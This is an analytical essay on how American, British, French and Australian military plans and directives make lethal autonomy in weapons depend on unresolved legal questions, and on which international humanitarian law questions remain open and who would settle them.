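# How military doctrine makes lethal autonomy depend on unresolved legal questions, and who resolves them

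## What does it mean to make autonomy wait for a legal answer?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have planned for such weapons for years, and their plans often say that permission must wait until someone settles certain legal questions. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) says that authorising a machine to make lethal combat decisions is "contingent upon political and military leaders ...".

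A statement like this is a conditional deferral. It permits some use of autonomy, but only after someone has answered a named question or a weapon has passed a named review. A complete deferral has five parts: the act it would later permit, the condition, the decider (the person or body with authority to declare the condition met), the rule that applies in the meantime, and a deadline.

The Air Force's sentence says a machine may be authorised to make lethal decisions only once "political and military leaders" have answered certain questions. The Air Force listed four: whether it is appropriate for machines to have this ability, in what circumstances to employ it, where responsibility for mistakes lies, and what limits to place on the machine's autonomy. It did not specify what would count as an answer, so two careful readers could disagree about whether anyone had met the condition. The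 phrase "political and military leaders" fits the President, Congress, the Secretary of Defense and many generals.

The passage is even less specific about the other two parts, the interim rule and the deadline. It gives no explicit interim rule. It describes how commanders would adjust a system's autonomy by type of mission, with humans watching and able to override it, but this assumes that leaders have already decided to allow some autonomy. One can infer that the machine has no such authority yet, but not that engineers should stop building towards it, since the plan's timeline runs on to full autonomy between fiscal years 2025 and 2047. The Air Force wanted the ethical discussions and policy decisions "in the near term" but set no date.

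The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supplies the decider and the interim rule that are missing here. It requires named officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, and if they refuse, the department must not develop or field the system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adds a deadline by giving the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) But the Secretary could update the directive on time without answering any of the four questions from 2009.

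### Three categories of autonomy

The stakes of a deferral depend on how much of the choice of target the armed force would hand over to the weapon. The Defense Department categorizes weapons on this basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the categories therefore depend on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a person picks the target and the missile steers itself there after launch. The Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. A munition sent to find and hit any tank of a given model is therefore not semi-autonomous,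 because the machine selects the target.

It can be unclear whether a weapon is still attacking a target its operator chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article written after the President's order, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's original choice has lapsed.

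An autonomous weapon system, as defined at the start, needs no such choice. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapon systems, although some news reports have said it does.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch its engagements and stop them. The US Navy's Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches. A semi-autonomous weapon also involves a person, but it has no target until somebody selects one, whereas a supervised autonomous weapon will go on to fire unless its operator stops it.

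Writers outside the Pentagon often call the three arrangements "human in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "human on the loop" (supervised) and "human out of the loop" (autonomous without supervision). The department caused some confusion in its 2023 directive by dropping the word "human" before "operator". But the directive also defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, so the change does not let a second machine serve as the operator.

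The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, so users reportedly run the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. An armed force that has deferred autonomy until a legal question is answered may therefore be able to adopt it by changing how it uses a weapon it already has.

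### The rules that the weapon's users must obey

The legal part of the condition comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, which American documents call the law of war. In its directive, the Department of Defense instructs those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to comply with IHL but does not restate its rules. Four of those rules matter most here.

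- **Distinction.** Attackers must direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
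- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
- **The ban on indiscriminate weapons.** No one may use a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

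Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty.

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack separately. The same weapon could comply with them against a warship on an empty sea and breach them in a crowded port. The ban on indiscriminate weapons, however, concerns what the weapon is capable of. So finding that a weapon is not inherently indiscriminate does not show that a commander may lawfully use it in a given place on a given day. Doctrine that defers autonomy until "legal questions" are resolved, without specifying them, leaves unclear whether it requires a finding about the weapon or about its use in a particular attack.

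### How firmly each document binds

Conditions on autonomy appear in roadmaps, doctrine, directives, statutes and treaties, listed here from weakest to strongest. The stronger the document, the harder it is for people who dislike a condition to delete it instead of meeting it.

A roadmap sets out what a service would like to have and by when. Secretary of the Air Force Michael Donley and the chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, approved the Flight Plan on 23 June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), and a single office at headquarters coordinated any modifications. Even the plan's immediate actions depended on the service finding the money. In February 2014 the Air Force replaced the whole document with a one-line entry in the change history of its *RPA Vector* (2014), and it did not need agreement from anyone outside the service.

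Doctrine is official guidance on how forces fight, which commanders follow unless the situation gives them good reason not to. In the United States, each service writes its own, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, publishes the joint doctrine that covers them all. The chairman's doctrine on autonomous weapons must comply with Directive 3000.09, so it ranks below the directive.

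A directive is binding policy for the whole department. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, approved the 2023 text, and a later deputy or secretary can replace it. The President can order them to do so, as happened in June 2026. Congress does not have to consent, but statutes listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons, and to report any waiver issued under it.

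Changing a statute requires an act of Congress and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the directive's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If this became law, a deputy secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive.

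A treaty ranks highest because no government can rewrite it alone. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, decide by consensus, so a single party can block a text. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a state may be able to withdraw. For the United States, consent normally requires the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. A later statute can also override a treaty within American law, though the United States would still owe the other parties its treaty obligations.

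A legal rule can be strongly binding without being precise about autonomous weapons. The treaty rules on distinction and proportionality are among the firmest a commander faces, but states drafted them without autonomous weapons in mind. The Air Force's Flight Plan directly addressed a machine's decision to kill, though it had almost no binding force.

### Constraint, ratchet or inoperative condition

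Once an armed force has written a condition down, it remains to be seen what the condition does to actual weapons.

A legal condition constrains autonomy if it stops, delays or changes a weapon that would otherwise have gone ahead. This is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the condition. Good evidence would be a record of a decision to refuse, postpone or redesign a particular weapon, in which the decision-maker gave the condition as the reason. The fact that a person still approves each strike is not enough, because a force that does not trust its software will keep an operator in charge whatever its lawyers think. Just Security notes that policies of restraint often derive from remaining technical limitations, such as vulnerability to hacking or the risk of hitting the wrong target.

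A ratchet is a series of steps that loosens limits or adds commitments and is hard to reverse. A single revision of a directive cannot show that one exists. An investigator would have to compare successive versions and look for exemptions that widen without narrowing again, or for money, units and training that accumulate while the legal question stays open. Reversal would also have to be difficult for some reason, such as a force's dependence on the weapon. The U.S. Air Force raised a similar concern in 2009, when it asked for early policy decisions so that development would not proceed without their guidance. Looser limits are not always a sign of a ratchet, because the decider may have answered the legal question before giving permission, in which case the deferral has ended. A single text can also move in both directions. The Senate committee's draft would put the review into law but,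 as the Arms Control Association reported, also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

An inoperative condition stays on paper but is never applied to an actual weapon. Signs of one would be a review to which no programme has ever submitted anything, or developers routinely describing their weapons in ways that avoid it. An empty public record proves little, because outsiders may be unable to tell a review that nobody uses from one that works in secret. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior US defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, which could reduce the uncertainty for those allowed to read it.

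A legal condition can constrain weapon design even if no review ever rejects an autonomous weapon. Suppose a programme manager expects a refusal and therefore designs the weapon so that an operator selects every target. The condition has changed the weapon, but the evidence would be in the design papers rather than the review files. The same condition may also hold back a drone swarm meant for attack while leaving alone a defensive gun that was deliberately exempted.

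## What did roadmaps and doctrines postpone, and to whom?

In 2009 the U.S. Air Force treated whether a machine could be authorised to kill as a question that leaders had to answer first. By 2026 the Pentagon was treating the law as a limit on a programme already under way. The change was uneven, and Directive 3000.09 partly explains it. From 2012 the directive gave the department a review process for certain weapons, so later planners had less reason to write down open questions.

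### American plans from 2007 to 2017

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* sets an engineering goal for armed unmanned systems, which is to provide "standardized and protected positive control measures" for the systems and their weapons by developing common technical architectures. The deadlines in its policy chapter came from Congress and concerned quantity. A third of deep-strike aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of the ground combat vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme by 2015. Remotely piloted aircraft would count towards the target, so Congress was not requiring machines that choose whom to attack. But it did commit the department to a schedule, and the department budgeted about $24 billion for unmanned systems between fiscal years 2007 and 2013.

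The Air Force's 2009 Flight Plan made the legal question explicit and left the four questions described earlier to "political and military leaders". The Air Force assigned only one part of this work to a named office, A10, a section of its headquarters staff. Its planners thought nuclear strike by unmanned aircraft might become technically feasible before safeguards existed, so they told A10 to work out what role such aircraft should play and to take the result through the Joint Staff and the combatant commands.

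The plan gives a date for nearly every entry in its list of immediate actions. The Air Force wanted to demonstrate a system for avoiding other aircraft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2010 and automatic take-off and landing for the MQ-9 Reaper drone by the fourth. It also set dates for proposing a policy on access to civilian airspace and for issuing guidance on the upkeep of hastily bought systems. No entry concerns a machine's authority to kill, although the plan calls for decisions on it "in the near term". The plan's charts seem to put the matter off much longer, since autonomy does not appear in the row of policy actions until the chart for fiscal years 2025 to 2047.

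Nine pages after first stating the condition, the planners reduced it to "assuming legal and policy decisions allow" in their description of that last phase, then explained how artificial intelligence would let aircraft make complex decisions. Elsewhere they allowed for a refusal, which suggests that they took the condition seriously despite this brief mention. They wanted to keep developing crewed aircraft alongside unmanned ones, so that the service could still threaten strategic targets if its data links failed or if it lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

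Two years later, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* roughly reversed the Air Force's approach by setting a firm interim rule with no condition for ending it. People would keep control over decisions to use force and over the choice of individual targets for unmanned systems "for the foreseeable future", a promise the roadmap makes twice. It also described current practice using a four-level scale from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". Armed unmanned systems were at the lowest level for decisions to engage, while defensive systems on crewed ships and at installations had for decades included modes at the third level, in which the machine can act under a person's supervision.

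The promise is weak because it sets no condition for when it ends. The department could drop it after a legal finding, or simply because its view of the foreseeable future had changed.

In the 2011 roadmap, the department said it still had to develop policies on "what decisions can be safely and ethically delegated" and under what conditions. It did not mention legality there because it treated the law of war as a duty already in force, citing its own 2006 directive. The open question was now one of safety and ethics. The department set no date for these policies, though it gave itself 12 months to plan how every current programme might move to open software architectures.

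The Air Force also had a strong practical reason to want more autonomy, because it needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock while budgets limited staff growth. The Department of Defense nonetheless warned that autonomy could erode human attention to "vital oversight in matters having potentially dangerous or lethal consequences". This concern is more specific than any in the Flight Plan.

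The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), came out after Directive 3000.09 had taken effect. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, observed that the roadmap distinguished unmanned systems from autonomous ones and raised some ethical policy questions. Galdorisi (2021), in *Rise of Autonomous Vehicles Impact on Maritime Ops*, pointed out that it also envisaged "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in the unmanned part of the force. That phrase gives a direction but does not specify any event that must happen first. Still, a drone's crew mostly flies, navigates and watches video, and a force can automate all of that without letting the machine pick a target.

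The wording changes most in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042*, released in August 2018. Discussing the challenges facing artificial intelligence, the department wrote that "policy and legal restrictions (including international) must also evolve". In 2009 the Air Force had asked leaders to resolve legal questions so that the answers could guide development. The 2018 roadmap instead treated the law as one of several things, along with testing methods and public trust, that had to catch up with the technology. The department was also confident that the performance of unmanned systems "can and will be shown" to meet the ethical requirements of the law of armed conflict.

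It is clearer than before who was to do this work, but still not fully clear. Various departmental and interagency groups would "continue to address" the diplomatic, policy and legal issues. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also commissioned a 90-day assessment of lethal autonomous weapons and AI. The deadline applied only to that study, and neither official committed to deciding anything once it was finished.

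C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) interpreted all this as restraint. Its reporter thought the Pentagon seemed content to wait for its own assessment and the international community's verdict, and noted that the goal for 2029 to 2042 was an armed robotic wingman with a "human decision to engage". The reporter was right about the goal, but it is doubtful that the Pentagon was content to wait, because the Department of Defense also reported that its planning guidance for 2018 to 2022 already included direction on developing autonomous weapons. The department described a possible international treaty chiefly as something that would "severely limit" American options if the United States chose to follow it.

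The Navy was more open about its aims. One goal in the Department of the Navy's *DON Strategic Roadmap for Unmanned Systems* is to "influence policy and law regarding the use of weaponized" unmanned systems, partly by developing policy that allows their use. The Navy also undertook to ensure that what it developed was legal. With this goal, the Navy was trying to influence the answers to the legal questions as well as waiting for them. It is not improper for a government to try to shape the law that will bind it, and every state in Geneva does so.

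### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on artificial intelligence that named no open legal question about autonomous weapons (Department of War, 2026). The omission is not surprising in itself, because the memorandum covered military AI as a whole, but two of its seven priority projects come close to the subject. Swarm Forge is a competition to find and scale up new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network is to build AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Both had six months to produce a first demonstration.

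The memorandum uses the law to limit what suppliers may forbid. An under secretary had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The department was also to use models free of supplier policies that might restrict lawful military applications. This wording assumes that somebody can tell which applications are lawful. That is seldom difficult for an office program, but in 2009 the Air Force had left the legality of weapons that select their own targets for political and military leaders to decide. The Secretary did not say who would now decide it.

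In the memorandum, the Secretary also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and to approach risk trade-offs and "other subjective questions" as if the country were at war. The memorandum gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Defense One (2026) reported that the "blockers" marked for removal included responsible AI and ethical considerations. That goes slightly beyond the text, which lists such things as data sharing, testing, certification and contracting as blockers and covers responsible AI under a separate heading. But a department would rely on testing and certification to find out whether a weapon can comply with the law, so waiving them could matter as much as deleting an ethical principle.

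On paper, the Pentagon moved from "resolve first" to something like "proceed, provided it is lawful". A service's 38-year plan and a cabinet secretary's order have different purposes, so comparing them requires some caution. The Secretary's order did not change the law of war, but it removed any suggestion that development should pause until the legal questions were answered.

### Britain, France and Australia

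Britain began in 2011 with a position close to the Air Force's. In Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Ministry of Defence accepted that showing how machines making independent decisions could operate legally would take considerable work. It advised policy-makers to take legal advice very early in any purchase. In the meantime, it had no intention of developing systems that worked without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. The note therefore set a condition and an interim rule but no deadline, and the ministry itself would probably decide when the condition was met. The note was also a weak commitment, because the armed forces use doctrine notes to raise issues before they have agreed doctrine.

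The same note set a very high bar for autonomy. A system had to understand higher-level intent and direction, and work out from that how to bring about a desired state; anything less was automated. The ministry kept this definition in Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), where it added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and doubted that they would exist for many years, if ever. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence objected that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments and asked the government to bring it into line, but the government declined.

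Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, relies much less on that boundary. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervising in real time or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. The condition therefore applies to weapons that could exist today, which is an improvement on 2017. It is harder to say what the condition requires, because the ministry decides case by case what involvement is appropriate. When another Lords committee recommended an agreed definition of autonomous weapons in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), the government again declined. In *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), the ministry then set duties to manage and test AI throughout its use, with no single legal question to settle beforehand.

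France has distinguished more sharply between what it refuses and what it permits. In an April 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister for the armed forces, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. By this it meant systems that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without human commanders assessing the situation. The committee thought such weapons would break the chain of command and could not be relied on to respect IHL. It named no finding that would make them acceptable, so this was a refusal rather than a deferral.

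The committee accepted partly autonomous lethal weapons provided that commanders set the mission and its limits, the machine is not allowed to give itself a new mission, and the weapon passes a legal review. It also favoured further research on autonomy, in part so that France could defend itself against opponents with fewer scruples. The committee only advises, so the minister makes the final decision on whether a weapon meets these conditions.

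Australia has postponed the least. *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper the government submitted in Geneva, describes a "system of control" that begins with law and policy and continues through design, testing, weapons review, training, targeting procedures and evaluation after use. On this view, a person need not intervene at the moment of firing if people have exercised enough control earlier. Different officials decide at different stages, and a weapon that fails at one should go no further. Officials therefore have to apply the condition as part of ordinary administration. The drawback is that a doubt about distinction may go unresolved, because a tester may leave it to the targeting staff, who may assume the tester has already dealt with it.

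### When a definition does the work of a condition

A government might promise not to develop autonomous weapons until lawyers are satisfied. That promise restrains it only if some weapon it might build counts as autonomous. If it defines autonomy as something close to human understanding, no weapon will qualify for decades, and the government can buy machines that find and attack targets by themselves without breaking its promise.

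Whether the Israeli Harpy, the radar-hunting drone described earlier, counts as autonomous depends on the definition. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition. It is an automated system under the British definition of 2011 and 2017, because it responds to a type of signal and does not understand intent. The French committee would probably have called it partly autonomous, because it stays within limits its users set.

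American planners have used a similar device at least once. In its 2017 roadmap, the Department of Defense stated that it had no autonomous weapon able to "search for, identify, track, select, and engage targets independent of a human operator's input". Yet in 2011 it had acknowledged that defensive systems with human-supervised autonomous modes had existed for decades. Both statements can be true if switching on such a system, or watching over it, counts as input. The longer list of verbs narrows the category, and a casual reader might conclude that the United States had no weapon that could choose a target.

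There are reasonable arguments for a demanding definition. A loose one would cover missile defences that navies have used for years, so a promise about autonomous weapons would be either impossible to keep or full of exceptions. A machine that reasons about its commander's wishes is also less predictable than an automated system, so a government may sensibly object to it more strongly. Weapons that fall outside a demanding definition are still subject to the law. Britain has to review automated weapons under Article 36, and its commanders have to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality when they use them.

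So the definition weakens the political promise but not the legal duty. The loss is still serious, because the promise was supposed to add to existing rules where they do not clearly answer the questions a weapon raises. Jeffrey Caton, writing for the U.S. Army War College, suggested treating autonomy as a function that varies with mission and context, not as a fixed property of a system. A condition could then apply to selecting a target in a given setting, and governments would have less to gain from arguing over how to classify the machine. But this would take more work to administer, because officials would have to revisit the same weapon whenever its use changed.

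### Were planners supposed to settle the law?

A defender of these documents could say that the complaint is misplaced, because planners forecast technology and coordinate spending. The Air Force has no power to decide what IHL requires of every state, and it would have been alarming if a team of drone specialists had tried. By noting that lethal autonomy depended on decisions above their level, the planners did their duty as staff and warned their superiors in good time.

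No one should fault the Flight Plan for failing to answer its four questions, but planners can assign a question without answering it, as the Air Force did for another legal obstacle in the same plan. Civil aviation rules require a pilot to see and avoid other aircraft, and a drone has no pilot on board. The Air Force could not rewrite those rules, which belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it named the headquarters offices responsible and told them to propose a policy to the Office of the Secretary of Defense by the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2009. Congress had meanwhile called for a joint executive committee to resolve disputes between the Pentagon and the FAA. According to the Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap, that committee had published a plan for Congress by October 2010.

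The comparison is not perfectly fair, since airspace rules were grounding aircraft at the time while autonomous targeting was still years away. That urgency probably explains much of the difference. Still, when the planners handed the airspace problem to someone else, they named who would resolve it and set a date, and they did neither for the question of a machine's authority to kill.

The table sets out what each government supplied. Where a deadline applies to something other than the legal question, the entry says so.

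| Document | Condition | Decider | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2007 roadmap | Technical control measures for armament | Pentagon acquisition officials | 2010 and 2015, for numbers of unmanned systems |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009 Flight Plan | Leaders resolve legal and ethical questions | "Political and military leaders" | "Near term", no date |
| Department of Defense, 2011 roadmap | None for ending human control; policies on delegation still to come | Not named | "Foreseeable future" |
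| Department of Defense, 2013 roadmap | None attached to the aim of gradually reducing human control | Not named for that aim | None for that aim |
| Department of Defense, 2017 roadmap | Legal and policy restrictions "must also evolve" | Working groups, with no final decider | 90 days, for a study |
| Department of War, 2026 AI strategy | Use must be lawful | Not named | 180 days, for contract wording |
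| UK Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 (2011) | Show that independent machine decisions can be lawful | Ministry of Defence | None |
| UK Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2 (2017) | None; no intention to develop fully autonomous weapons | Ministry of Defence | None |
| UK AI policy (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Ministry of Defence, case by case | None |
| French Defence Ethics Committee (2021) | Human command, set limits and legal review for partly autonomous weapons; full autonomy refused | Minister for the armed forces | None |
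| Australian "system of control" (2019) | Controls at each stage of a weapon's life | Different officials at each stage | Before the next stage |

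## Which legal questions are unresolved, and what kind of answer would each need?

When these documents make autonomy depend on unresolved legal questions, they seldom specify the questions. Lawyers and diplomats mostly argue about four: whether a person must decide on each attack, whether a judgment made before launch can satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions, who is responsible when the weapon hits the wrong target, and whether the principle of humanity forbids machines from killing people.

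These questions need different kinds of answer. Suppose a soldier waves a white flag at an armed drone. Whether the drone's software can recognise the flag is a factual question that engineers can settle by testing. What the flag means is a question of interpretation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. Each state can instruct its own forces, but a common meaning requires the states to agree. Whether a machine should have the power to kill the soldier at all is a moral and political question. A government lawyer reviewing the drone cannot answer it, because the lawyer's job is to apply existing law.

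Some objections that sound legal are largely factual. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics who hold that autonomous weapons, by their technical nature, cannot satisfy the rule of distinction. Testers can check that claim weapon by weapon, and a drone that homes in on radar may pass where one that hunts infantry fails. But someone must first decide what to test for, and the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik pointed out in *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026) that developers struggle to turn abstract legal norms into concrete specifications. Measuring how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier does not establish how many such mistakes the law allows.

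### Must a person decide on each attack?

The United States and the ICRC agree that IHL's duties fall on people. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States wrote that the rules bind combatants and "do not impose duties on machines". The two differ over what counts as an attack, and therefore over what a person has to decide. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Under that definition, a weapon that fires at ten vehicles in six hours could be carrying out one attack or ten.

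Those who want a separate human decision each time can appeal to the wording of the protocol. It addresses several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it makes an object a lawful target only if destroying it offers a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A person who does not know that a vehicle exists has hardly decided to attack it and cannot weigh its circumstances. According to a summary by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), some participants in its meeting that year argued that human judgment has to be close in time to the attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes a related view, that only people can really carry out these rules because their drafters had people in mind.

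The opposing case rests on weapons that armed forces already use. Soldiers who lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass do not know which tank will set one off. A commander who switches on an active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets and missiles, does not know which ones it will hit. The United States considers both compatible with IHL if the commander intends to hit only military objectives and the weapon is reliable enough. It adds that merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack". In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States also said that the machine itself does not have to judge whether a target is a military objective.

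The ICRC takes a position between these two. It counts each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but treats each attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. One person can therefore decide on ten attacks at once without approving each shot, but must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it. The ICRC also draws on the law of mines, since a CCW protocol applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers put a mine in place.

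The ICRC's reading seems better because a person has to perform the duties that apply to an attack. If activation were not part of the attack, the attack might not begin until the weapon fired, and by then no person would be making decisions. The United States avoids this problem by having the commander weigh the risk to civilians at activation, so the two positions are closer than their wording suggests.

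States are interpreting "attack" for themselves because no experiment can settle what the word means. In September 2026 Turkey told the Geneva group, according to a United Nations transcript, that it understood the words "control and human judgment" in the group's report to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey's understanding can guide Turkish forces but does not bind anyone else.

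### How long does a judgment made before launch last?

Anyone who attacks from a distance judges proportionality in advance. An artillery officer estimates the harm to civilians before firing, and the legality of that decision depends on what the officer could foresee. The dispute about autonomous weapons is over how long a period and how large an area one estimate can cover.

*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says that a commander estimating civilian harm should consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it selects targets, the danger to bystanders when it hits the right target, how many military targets are around, and how well any precautions work. Testing and intelligence can supply most of this. If a weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a military one, it has about a 1% chance of attacking one in a day on a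 track that ten civilian lorries use, but would attack about five on a motorway that carries 5,000. The commander still has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive, because no test can measure that.

The United States and the ICRC also seem to add up harm differently. The United States compares the total harm expected from using the weapon with the total expected advantage, which may include diverting the enemy's resources or steering its movements. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate. It lets a commander count a wider advantage only when the strikes belong to one finite attack, such as when several drones hit radars in an assault on an air-defence system. Under this approach, a commander could not use the value of nine strikes to justify an unrelated tenth that foreseeably kills civilians for little gain.

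Neither gives a maximum in hours or square kilometres. The ICRC's reasoning implies the limit depends on how quickly a target's legal status can change. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will very likely still be one tomorrow. A civilian bus that carries troops is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, where no civilians are present, with limits on duration, area and scale.

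Precautions are harder to complete in advance, because the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch. The ICRC concludes that advance instructions alone are not enough, and that an attacker may have to choose another weapon if that would allow a person to intervene. The United States has argued that using an autonomous weapon may itself be a precaution, since a system that targets enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. Both positions could be right in different battles. Human supervision is also a limited safeguard, as the ICRC (2019) has acknowledged, because supervisors may trust the machine too readily or lose track of the situation.

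### Who answers for the wrong target?

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus that its commander never meant to attack. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, but only if they break a rule. The United States accepts this responsibility for autonomous weapons, but it also maintains that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. If everyone tested and used the weapon properly and it failed anyway, the victims' families might have no claim under that law.

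Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must normally mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who honestly expects the weapon to hit tanks has not intentionally attacked a bus, however careless the launch was. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, have generally been stricter.

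Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be responsible if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was about to break the law, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) includes the relevant rules, Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, among those that matter for military AI. The doctrine covers some carelessness that the intent requirement excludes, but it assumes that a subordinate commits the offence. A machine has no criminal intent, so there may be no subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent.

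Scholars use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, or in a way that would be unlawful if a person had chosen it, and nobody meets the legal test for blame. *Warfare* (2026) gives the natural reply that a person chose to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. The United States holds designers, officials, commanders and operators responsible for their own decisions, and it expects automatic logs to make investigations easier. A contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog urged the Geneva group to discuss real capabilities instead of "so-called unaccountable commanders".

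Soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians by honest mistake, and the law does not usually treat this as a crime, so the accountability gap is not entirely new. Autonomy could widen it, because what would once have been a soldier's mistaken decision becomes a malfunction that many people may have contributed to. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet about Ukraine, notes that existing treaties and customary law do not explicitly divide responsibility among operators, commanders and manufacturers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

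A court could decide whether recklessness is enough for a conviction and whether command responsibility extends to machines. Whether anyone should go to prison for using an autonomous weapon carelessly is a political choice. A state can act on this alone by making it an offence under its own military law to use a weapon outside the conditions in which its engineers tested it.

### Does the Martens clause forbid machines to kill people?

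The Martens clause takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. The clause was meant to stop anyone from arguing that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed.

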